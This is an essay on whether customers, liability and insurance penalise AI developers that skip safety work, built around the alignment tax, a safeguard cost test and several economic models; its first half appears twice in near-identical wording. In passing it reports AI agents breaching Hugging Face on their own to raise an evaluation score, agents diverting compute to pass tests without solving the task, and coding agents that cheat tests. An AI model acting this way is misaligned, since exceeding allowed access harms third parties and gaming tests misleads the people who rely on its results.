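# Whether customers, liability and insurance penalize unsafe AI or let its harms be externalized

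## Why might an unsafe AI system beat a safe one in the market?

AI reaches most of its users as a commercial product, so a product that costs more to make safe has to compete with products that skip the expense. The company that trains an AI model, its developer, can spend months testing the model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use it after release. A rival that leaves out some of this work can release sooner, charge less or sell a model that refuses less often. If customers choose the rival, the careful developer loses sales and some of the money for its next model. If this happens over several generations of models, the leading companies will be those that took the most risk, and costly safety methods will go unused even if they work well.

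People inside the industry make this argument as readily as its critics do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Axios (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the standard example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

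An unsafe AI system might beat a safe one in the market, but this is a prediction. In the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the case for concern rested on economic theory and studies of other industries, because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Whether the prediction holds depends on how much safety costs a developer and how much of the harm from skipping it the developer bears.

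### What safety costs a developer

The *alignment tax*, sometimes called the safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from making a system safe rather than merely useful. EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, a short encyclopedia entry, credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it: getting developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them agree as a group, and reducing it. Reducing the tax is attractive where developers compete, because rivals don't need to reach an agreement before adopting a method with a low tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to a model's general abilities. Its technique adds synthetic text to the data a developer already uses for training, and appears to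 reduce general ability only slightly.

Researchers can measure the performance part of the tax. For reasoning, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ordinary safety training on each of three datasets made a model of about seven billion parameters safer but worse at reasoning. A modified version of the training largely preserved the model's reasoning ability and made it about as safe as ordinary training did, or safer. The size of the tax depended on the training method, which supports the recommendation in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation and safety, to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

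These measurements are narrow, though. Seven billion parameters is small for a leading commercial model. A reasoning score also doesn't reflect the months spent on testing or the customers lost when a model refuses a request, which probably matter more to a developer in a hurry.

### How harm can return to the developer

A developer that skips a safeguard may never have to pay for any harm that results. Economists call a harm an *externality* when it falls on people outside a transaction and the price does not reflect it. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a system that helps people make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

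Companies bear some of the consequences when their AI systems cause harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the textbook result that companies invest the socially optimal amount in a product's safety if markets work well and buyers know exactly how much harm to expect from it. Real buyers know much less. The paper lists market forces, liability law and regulation as the usual sources of pressure on companies to make their products safe. Insurance belongs with liability law on that list, because insurers charge companies for taking on the risk of having to pay damages.

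Customers can refuse to buy, pay less or leave after an accident. Many customers are deployers, companies that use a developer's model in their own products or operations. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which a developer can charge deployers more for a safer AI model. Courts can make a developer compensate people it has harmed, including people who never bought anything from it. An insurer can refuse to cover a system that lacks a safeguard or charge more to cover it, so that a possible court judgment years away raises costs this year. An insurer that charges careful and careless developers the same premium puts no such pressure on them.

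### A test for when a safeguard survives

Suppose that dropping a safeguard gains the developer an amount G, from money saved, an earlier release and extra sales. Dropping it also adds a probability p of a harm whose total cost, to everyone, is H. The developer bears a share s of that cost through lost sales, damages or premiums. A developer that looks only at its own accounts drops the safeguard when

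G > p × s × H.

Society as a whole loses from the decision when its gain is smaller than p × H. The share s does not affect this comparison because it only determines who bears the loss.

If an unsafe AI system brings a gain of $50 million but adds a 1% chance of a harm costing $20 billion, the expected harm is $200 million, regardless of how much the developer pays.

| Share borne (s) | Expected penalty (p × s × H) | Developer's gain (G) | Developer's choice |
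|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $50 million | Drops the safeguard |
| 25% | $50 million | $50 million | Indifferent |
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Keeps the safeguard |

If the developer bears 10% of the harm, dropping the safeguard leaves it $30 million ahead on average and leaves other people with an expected loss of $180 million. At 50%, it keeps the safeguard. The break-even share is G ÷ (p × H), here 25%. The premise therefore requires only that developers bear less than the break-even share, not that they be reckless or indifferent.

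In practice, nobody knows p, so the decision depends on the developer's own estimate, which a company eager to release may set too low. The test also treats a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million, though losing $20 billion would ruin many companies. A developer that can't pay the full damages would bear a smaller share of the largest harms, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of this problem among the major developers.

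G may overstate what society gains, because sales that a developer takes from a rival only move money between companies, and the customers have a model either way. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million comes from a rival, so the real gain is $10 million, and the added probability is only 0.2%, so the expected harm is $40 million. Even full liability would not fix this case, because a developer that bore *all* of the harm would still come out $10 million ahead by dropping the safeguard, while society would lose $30 million. G can also understate society's gain, since customers may get more out of an early release than they pay for it.

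Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much a contest of this kind could speed up development. Three developers race through a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. Speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy what all three have at stake, but each developer counts only its own third of that loss. In the model, the developers finish in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much of their computing power goes into research. Such a rule would not make any developer fall behind the others, because all three would slow down together.

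In this model, making each developer bear the whole danger would remove only part of the pressure to hurry. Gan compares the probability of catastrophe under racing with that under the common rule, and calculates how much of the difference comes from the contest. The result depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the shared danger first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference if full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent.

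The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the incentive to win so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. The developers' goal in the model also excludes sales to customers during the race, so we cannot use it to learn whether buyers would punish the fastest developer.

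### Replies to the premise

A small alignment tax can put a company out of business only if the market is very efficient, with many rivals, buyers who switch quickly, and margins so thin that a few percent of extra cost decides who survives. The market for the most capable models looks very different. A handful of large companies dominate it, and they have had enough slack to hold back finished models for months. Companies near bankruptcy do not pause their own model training, but according to Axios, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a security breach in the summer of 2026 forced his company to do so.

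This reply works for small taxes but is weaker for large ones. A market with few sellers can still be a race if they believe the winner will take most of the prize, and the race in Gan's model has only three developers. A company with enough slack to afford a tax may also choose not to pay it.

Another reply is that constraints may not reduce a model's value. A language model fresh from its initial training will continue any text in any direction, and almost nobody wants to buy that. Customers want the model after developers have narrowed its behaviour. Some abilities that feature in catastrophe scenarios, such as planning over millions of years, have no commercial value today, so a developer loses nothing by leaving them out. But each extension of a model's planning ability, from minutes up to years, adds commercial value, so developers have a reason to keep extending it and no obvious point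 at which to stop.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that work that makes an AI system safer can also make it more capable, which is what the title means by a negative tax. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This made models less toxic and much more useful, and developers with little interest in catastrophic risk adopted it because they could not compete otherwise. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic finding that this training improved the abilities of large models, while models below about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

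Readers of the essay raised objections about the limits of the example that seem to me largely correct.

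## Why might an unsafe AI system beat a safe one in the market?

Most people use AI through commercial products, and making those products safe adds costs that competitors can avoid. The company that trains an AI model, its developer, can spend months testing the model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use it after release. A rival that skips some of this work can release sooner, charge less or sell a model that refuses less often. If customers choose the rival, the careful developer loses sales and some of the money for its next model. If this happens over several generations of models, the leading companies will be the ones that took the most risk, and costly safety methods will go unused even if they work well.

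A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives this standard example. People inside the industry make the argument as readily as its critics do. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) borrows a term from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had held back.

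It seems right to treat a market advantage for unsafe AI systems as a possibility. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) based its case for concern on economic theory and studies of other fields, because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The advantage is therefore a prediction, and it depends on how much safety costs a developer and how much of the harm from skipping it that developer bears.

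### What safety costs a developer

The *alignment tax*, sometimes called the safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from making an AI system safe rather than merely useful. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Alignment tax* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, either by persuading them individually or by helping them agree as a group. The other is to reduce it, which is attractive where developers compete because a method with a low tax needs no agreement among rivals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to a model's general abilities. Its own technique adds synthetic text to the data a developer already uses for training, and appears to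 reduce general ability only slightly.

Researchers can measure the performance part of the tax. For reasoning, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's performance after safety training, or zero if performance didn't fall. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ordinary safety training on each of three datasets made a model of about seven billion parameters safer but worse at reasoning. A modified version of the training largely preserved the model's reasoning ability and made it about as safe as ordinary training did, or safer. The size of the tax depended on the method, which supports the recommendation in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation and safety, to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

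These measurements are narrow, though. Seven billion parameters is small for a leading commercial model, and a reasoning score doesn't measure the months spent on testing or the customers who leave after the model refuses a request. A developer in a hurry probably cares more about those delays and lost customers than about the score.

### How harm can return to the developer

If a developer skips a safeguard and someone gets hurt, the developer may never have to pay for the harm. Economists call a harm an *externality* when it falls on people outside a transaction and the price does not reflect it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that helps people make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

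Companies do bear some of the harm their AI systems cause. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the textbook result that if markets work well and everyone knows how much harm to expect from a product, companies should invest the socially optimal amount in its safety. Real buyers know much less. The paper lists market forces, liability law and regulation as the usual sources of pressure to invest in safety. Insurance is closely tied to liability, because insurers take on the risk of having to pay and charge companies for it.

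Customers can refuse to buy, pay less or leave after an accident. Many of them are deployers, companies that use a developer's model in their own products or operations. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which a developer can charge deployers more for a safer system. Courts can make a developer compensate people it has harmed, including people who never bought anything from it. An insurer can refuse to cover a system that lacks a safeguard, or charge more to cover it. The higher premium is due this year, while a court judgment might come years later or not at all. If careful and careless developers pay the same premium, it gives them no reason to add safeguards.

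### A test for when a safeguard survives

Suppose that dropping a safeguard gains the developer an amount G, from money saved, an earlier release and extra sales. Dropping it also adds a probability p of a harm whose total cost, to everyone, is H. The developer bears a share s of that cost through lost sales, damages or premiums. A developer that looks only at its own accounts drops the safeguard when

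G > p × s × H.

The decision leaves society worse off when the total gain to society is smaller than p × H. The share s does not affect this comparison because it only determines who pays.

If dropping a safeguard brings a gain of $50 million but adds a 1% chance of a harm costing $20 billion, it adds $200 million in expected harm, whoever pays for it.

| Share borne (s) | Expected penalty (p × s × H) | Developer's gain (G) | Developer's choice |
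|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $50 million | Drops the safeguard |
| 25% | $50 million | $50 million | Indifferent |
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Keeps the safeguard |

A developer that bears 10% of the expected harm comes out $30 million ahead on average by dropping the safeguard, while other people bear an expected loss of $180 million. If its share were 50%, the same developer would keep the safeguard. The break-even share is G ÷ (p × H), here 25%. The premise holds even if developers aren't reckless, as long as the share they bear stays below the break-even point.

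In practice, nobody knows p, so a developer must rely on its own estimate, which a company eager to release may set too low. The test also treats a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million, though losing $20 billion would ruin many companies. A developer too poor to pay the damages would bear a smaller share of the largest harms, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of this problem among the major developers.

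G may also overstate what society gains, because sales that a developer takes from a rival are only a transfer, and the customers have a model either way. Suppose that $40 million of the $50 million comes from a rival, so that the real gain is $10 million, and that the added probability is only 0.2%, so that the expected harm is $40 million. Even a developer liable for all of the harm would still drop the safeguard, because it would come out $10 million ahead, while society would lose $30 million. G can understate society's gain too, since customers may get more out of an early release than they pay for it.

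*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much this kind of competition could speed up AI development. In the model, three developers race through a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. Speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy what all three have at stake, but each developer counts only its own third of that loss. They finish in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much of their computing power goes into research. Such a rule would not make any developer fall behind the others, because all three would slow down together.

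In this model, making each developer bear the whole danger would only partly reduce the rush. Gan estimates how much of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule comes from the contest. The share depends on whether the contest or the shared danger is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference if full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent.

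These numbers are meant to illustrate a mechanism, not to forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the incentive to win so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. The prize in the model also doesn't depend on serving customers, so the model doesn't show whether buyers would punish the fastest developer.

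### Replies to the premise

A small alignment tax would drive a company out of business only in a very efficient market, with many rivals, buyers who switch quickly, and margins so thin that a few percent of extra cost decides who survives. The market for the most capable models looks little like that. A handful of large companies dominate it, and some have had enough slack to hold back finished models for months. According to Axios, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a security breach in the summer of 2026 forced his company to pause model training. A company with no room for extra cost could hardly have done so.

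This reply works for small taxes but is weaker for large ones. A market with few sellers can still be a race if the sellers believe that the winner will take most of the prize, and in Gan three sellers are enough. A company with enough slack to pay the tax may also choose not to.

Constraints on a model may not reduce its value. After its initial training, a language model will continue any text in any direction, and almost nobody wants to buy that. Developers narrow its behaviour to make a model that sells. Some abilities that feature in stories of catastrophe, such as planning over millions of years, have no commercial value today, so a developer loses nothing by leaving them out. But each extension of planning ability, from minutes to years, is commercially valuable, so a developer has reason to keep extending it and no obvious point at which to stop.

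*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that the tax can be negative, meaning that work that makes a system safer also makes it more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. This made models less toxic and much more useful, and developers with little interest in catastrophic risk adopted it because they could not compete otherwise. The essay also quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic that this kind of training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models below about 10 billion parameters.

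Readers of the essay raised objections that limit how far the example applies. One pointed out that developers had trained for harmlessness and helpfulness together. If they had asked people to reward only helpful answers, the models would probably have been at least as capable, and each refusal still makes a model less useful in deployment. Another noted that spending on safety is a tax whenever the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere. Safety work may also make AI more useful on average while the nearest safe version of a very powerful system remains harder to build than the nearest dangerous one.

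The average hardly matters for the test, because developers will adopt safeguards that pay for themselves without any pressure from courts or insurers. They may skip the rest, where G is positive.

A related idea is the alignment *windfall*, a safety investment that a company expects to raise its profits within about a year. For example, an AI research assistant has to be accurate to sell if its users stake their reputations on its answers. Tools for looking inside a model help its developer find faults, and a reputation for care helps with hiring. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 similarly acknowledged that a risky release could damage trust and reputation, and that developers with long-term plans may therefore have more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. But companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about, and a company that finds one has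 a motive to keep the method secret.

Anthropic has bet on AI companies competing on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In the same essay, he writes that over a few months he became convinced that investing in prevention was not enough, and that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up. He built a company on the idea that careful development can succeed commercially, so his change of mind is some evidence that the idea doesn't address the whole problem.

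### Who suffers the harm

Bengio and colleagues argue that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Each of these features lowers s. When a harm is spread over millions of people, each victim may lose too little to sue or change supplier. A delayed harm arrives after the developer has collected the revenue. If victims cannot trace a harm, they don't know whom to sue. Tracing is especially hard with AI because developers keep much of their risk management private, and because the developer, the builder of an application, the deployer and the user may all have contributed. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether existing liability law is adequate for such harms.

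The premise could therefore hold for some harms and fail for others, depending largely on who suffers them. A buyer is in the best position to push back. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, deletes the files of the company that deployed it, the company knows about the harm, has a contract and can switch to another supplier.

An identifiable third party harmed by an AI system has no contract to enforce and no business to withdraw. Examples include a person shown in a fabricated intimate image and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios describes the breach of Hugging Face as part of an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Such victims depend mostly on the courts, though a bad enough incident may also frighten customers.

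Harm to the public is spread across many people in small or uncertain amounts. If AI makes fraud a little more convincing, banks, shops and pensioners all lose some money, and hardly any of them could show which model wrote the message that fooled them. The developer's own customers may not notice the harm.

Some catastrophes would harm everyone, including the developer and its customers. This gives the developer a stake in avoiding them, so s is above zero, but its loss would be a tiny part of the total, and there may be no court or insurer left to add to it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, and that nobody would hold them liable if that AI caused human extinction.

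The market may only partly restrain a fault that harms both the buyer and everyone else. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing power from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Diversion reduces the firm's output and makes the remaining useful computing power more valuable. This restrains the agents, because in the model they give some weight to profit. But diversion also raises the probability of a loss that hits all firms together. Investors in AI take that loss into account, but each treats its probability as fixed because one firm's contribution is negligible. As a result, no one is penalized for raising it. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the model's parameters. Their central answers implied little diversion and little extra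 danger from the common loss for now, while their adverse scenarios implied much greater losses.

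## Do business customers pay for reliable and controllable AI?

Suppose a travel agency puts an AI chatbot on its website. If the chatbot invents a refund policy, the agency must honour it or face an angry customer. If the chatbot ignores an instruction to pass complaints to a human, deletes a booking or opens records without permission, the agency has to repair the damage. The agency would pay to avoid these faults, so a developer whose model has fewer of them can charge more. This part of safety is close to what economists call a *private good*, whose benefits go to whoever buys it.

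Other safeguards mainly prevent harm to third parties. A travel agency, for example, gains little from a chatbot that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because its customers don't ask about that.

Many safeguards protect both the buyer and outsiders. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that many businesses find it harder to push Anthropic's Claude models into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. Leaked secrets and hate speech hurt the deployer, while a bioweapon could hurt anyone. Limits on what an agent can access also protect both groups. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed an outsider, but few companies would want agents that do this to have access to their own files.

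What buyers want overlaps only partly with what makes AI safe, because buyers pay for models that they themselves can control. A fraudster also wants a model that follows instructions, keeps to its task and gets its facts right. It is less clear who would pay for research into whether a model hides its aims. A travel agency has little use for that research, but a company that wants an agent to work on its accounts unsupervised might value it highly.

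### How safety can earn money for a developer

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models how much a market would invest in making AI safer for the businesses that buy it. Its example is a group of competing travel agencies that all rent the same AI model from one developer. The AI model cuts their costs but sometimes gives unqualified legal advice, such as on the terms for cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. In the main version of the theory, the developer bears none of this loss directly and invests in safety only because it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

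The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Each company looks ahead to the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with sales.

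An agency's cost per unit sold, before the fee, is

c = a + b ÷ N^β

N is the amount of useful safety data behind the chatbot. The cost a would remain even with a perfectly trained AI model, b sets how much cost more data can remove, and β sets how quickly that cost falls. If β is ½, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the removable cost. Going from 100 examples to 400 therefore saves twice as much as going from 400 to 1,600. Tsoy takes the formula's shape from scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI models' errors shrink as training data grows.

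The useful data comes from two places:

N = k + n^ρ

Here k is the number of examples the agency collects, n is the number the developer collects, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data carries over to the agency's work. If ρ is ½, 10,000 of the developer's examples help an agency as much as 100 of its own, but they help every agency at once.

An agency adds data until another example would cost more than it saves. If the developer supplies more data, the agency adds less, but the total never falls.

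### Too much safety from deployers, too little from the developer

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so the agency sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Taking those customers raises the agency's profit but not the industry's, so competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

The effect can be large. If five agencies sell moderately similar trips (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), then according to Tsoy's formulas, for every dollar one agency gains from lower costs, its rivals together lose about 57 cents. The agencies would earn more if they all agreed to do less safety training, but none wants to be the only one with a worse chatbot.

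This is too much safety only from the companies' point of view. Travellers benefit from lower prices, and when Tsoy's welfare measure adds that benefit to profits, the same five agencies invest slightly too little. Ten such agencies would invest too much even by this measure. The measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. An appendix adds this harm, which usually strengthens the case for safety training. It doesn't always, because training makes the chatbot cheaper to use, so agencies sell more, and each extra sale brings some risk that training can't remove.

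Competition between deployers can therefore increase safety, the reverse of the race described in the previous section. But adding competitors doesn't necessarily make AI safer, because as the number of agencies grows, each one earns less and lowers its target for safety training.

One round of training by the developer benefits all the agencies, so it is often the cheapest way to make the chatbot safer. But the developer pays for the training before it negotiates with the agencies, and it then gets only a share of the gain, which depends on its bargaining power. Suppose each negotiation splits the gain evenly, the agencies pay a flat subscription, and ρ is again ½. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, the developer collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay for more as a group, but each negotiates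 separately.

Travellers may never notice that the developer has done too little training, because the agencies make up the difference as long as they are adding their own data. This is wasteful, since each agency pays for training that the developer could have done once for all of them. The chatbots end up less safe than they should be when the best plan would have the developer train beyond the point where any single agency would stop.

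In Tsoy's theory, a developer earns more and invests more in safety if it charges a flat subscription instead of charging by the token, the small unit of text that AI companies bill for. Charging by the token raises the cost of each sale, so agencies use the AI model less.

### When the developer is liable

An appendix to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows that a developer may not invest more in safety even if courts make it pay for accidents. Suppose the agencies already pay $1 million a year in compensation for bad advice, and a new rule makes the developer pay half of it. The developer raises its fees to recover the money, so every company's profit stays the same, and so does the amount of safety training.

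A rule that creates *new* liability, for harm that nobody in the supply chain paid for before, does change the outcome. If training can prevent most of the accidents, the companies gain more from training and do more of it. Otherwise, the liability works more like a tax on every booking. The agencies sell less, so safer behaviour improves fewer sales, and investment in training can fall.

Moving a loss between a developer and its deployers may therefore have little effect, while making them pay for losses that used to fall on outsiders can have a large one. The share s in the previous section's test should then include the losses deployers bear, at least if they can bargain with the developer as smoothly as Tsoy assumes. In this version of the game, the developer also bargains over how much safety training each agency does, because it now pays when an agency is careless.

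The theory excludes catastrophic risk by design and covers only smaller errors, whose frequency falls steadily as training data grows. It also assumes that more safety data never makes an AI model less useful. Tsoy argues that the companies have already chosen the balance between safety and usefulness that costs them least, so extra data only helps them get closer to it. This assumption is reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot that misstates cancellation terms, because the agency and the traveller want the same answer. But it leaves out the harder cases, in which a safeguard protects strangers and annoys the customer.

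The main version of the model also has only one developer, so it can't show a careless developer beating a careful one. Tsoy sketches a version with several developers, where competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. A rival developer's offer strengthens an agency's bargaining position, but it doesn't change how much another safety example would save.

### What businesses say and what they buy

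In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups building AI applications. It concluded that performance drives their choices, and that they keep choosing the most capable models over cheaper and faster ones. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had switched to Claude 4 Sonnet, which left them little time to learn how the model misbehaves before switching.

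The same investor had reported something different the year before. Willison (2024) quotes its finding that organizations moving to a new language model most often gave security and safety as a reason (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). This is the best survey evidence here that safety attracts customers, but it is weak because the four percentages are close and "security and safety" can include keeping company data private as well as keeping a model under control. Respondents can also say that safety matters without spending anything on it.

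A later survey comes from a sponsor with the opposite interest, the OpenAI investor a16z. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report on 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Of these companies, 65% preferred products from established suppliers when available, citing trust, easy integration and simpler purchasing. Trust in a familiar supplier has commercial value, but it isn't evidence that the supplier's AI model is easier to control.

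A buyer that cares about control could demand a contract that includes the right to audit the system, a limit on what an agent may do without approval, or an *indemnity*, a promise by the developer to cover certain losses. In Tsoy's theory, if an indemnity only moved an existing loss to the developer, the developer would charge the buyer a higher fee. A strict limit on permissions could do more, because it can prevent the loss. Market shares don't show how often buyers win such terms, because they record only which supplier a company uses.

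Spending records avoid some of the problems with surveys. Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for businesses, tracks how many of its customers pay each AI developer. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp then changed its method (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, 2026), so the April figures aren't comparable with later ones. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) puts Anthropic at 44.8% and OpenAI at 40.6% for October.

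| Source | Who was counted | What was measured | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 150 technical decision-makers | Share of AI use in working products | 32% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Companies using the developer's models in production | 44% | 78% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Businesses that use Ramp | Businesses paying the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% |

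In each investor's survey, the company that investor backs comes out ahead, although the surveys also covered different companies and measured different things. The Decoder (2026) points out that Ramp's figures show whether a business pays a developer, but not how much it spends or how much it uses the products, and that the sample leans heavily towards the United States.

It's also unclear how easily a dissatisfied buyer can leave. In the survey by Menlo Ventures, only 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Wang and colleagues think switching is becoming more expensive. But they also found that 81% of companies were using or testing three or more model families, and Ramp called the cost of moving between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools minimal. A company that already pays several developers can punish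 one by moving some of its work to another, without cancelling a contract.

Pressure to cut costs limits what buyers will pay for any kind of quality. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), some businesses have made cheaper models the company-wide default, and the average price of a million tokens fell by 41% from its peak in March 2026. Few have moved to the cheapest suppliers, though. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that in June only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used the platforms offering open and Chinese models, and nearly all of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Businesses that pay for the more expensive suppliers could be paying extra for trust or for better results.

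People still supervise most of the AI that businesses buy. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that business use of AI falls sharply at the weekend, as other card spending does, whereas use by agents working around the clock would be more even. This could mean that buyers don't need a very controllable model, because an employee catches the mistakes. It could also mean that they don't trust agents to work unsupervised, in which case a developer whose agents they did trust could sell much more.

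### Do they buy control or coding?

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) paraphrases Amodei as saying that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. He made a more modest claim to Kahn: "Businesses value trust and reliability." If he is right, Anthropic's growth is evidence that the market rewards at least some safety work.

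Some business customers do seem to choose AI models they consider secure and reliable. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed his company towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers choose Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. But both work for companies that sell Claude or build on it, so they have reason to make it sound appealing.

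Businesses may instead buy Claude because it writes good code. Kahn himself concludes that Claude wins business customers largely by doing their tasks better, particularly coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps, and kept OpenAI and Google models for other features. In the Menlo Ventures survey, Anthropic had 32% of the overall market but 42% of the market for code generation, twice OpenAI's share. More than a year later, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

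Customer support helps to compare the two explanations because control matters there and coding doesn't. A chatbot talks directly to the public, so its mistakes embarrass the company, as in the travel-agency example. If businesses chose Anthropic mainly for control, it should do especially well in customer support. But Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI led there, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives pointed to its rapid gains in capability. OpenAI's early start may explain some of its lead, and the survey's sponsor has a stake in OpenAI, but the pattern favours the coding explanation.

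Customer support's share of the spending that Kharazian could classify is also growing quickly, from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. He expects this work to suit cheaper and faster models. If he is right, companies like Tsoy's travel agencies may choose models mainly on price.

Reliability in the sense of uptime wasn't decisive either. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's figures around the time Anthropic's users were complaining of frequent outages, usage limits and worse results. Buyers evidently tolerated these problems in a model they found useful.

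But the two explanations overlap. A coding agent that ignores half of its instructions, or cheats to pass the tests, is both poorly controlled and bad at coding. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei included software development in the high-value work for which businesses want reliable systems. Kahn also found that most large companies would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, though he warned that this could change as the gap between models narrows. So businesses do pay for reliability, but mostly as part of performance. How Anthropic sells its models also matters. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers, and Kahn notes that Amazon's cloud service, the largest in the world, brings it many of them.

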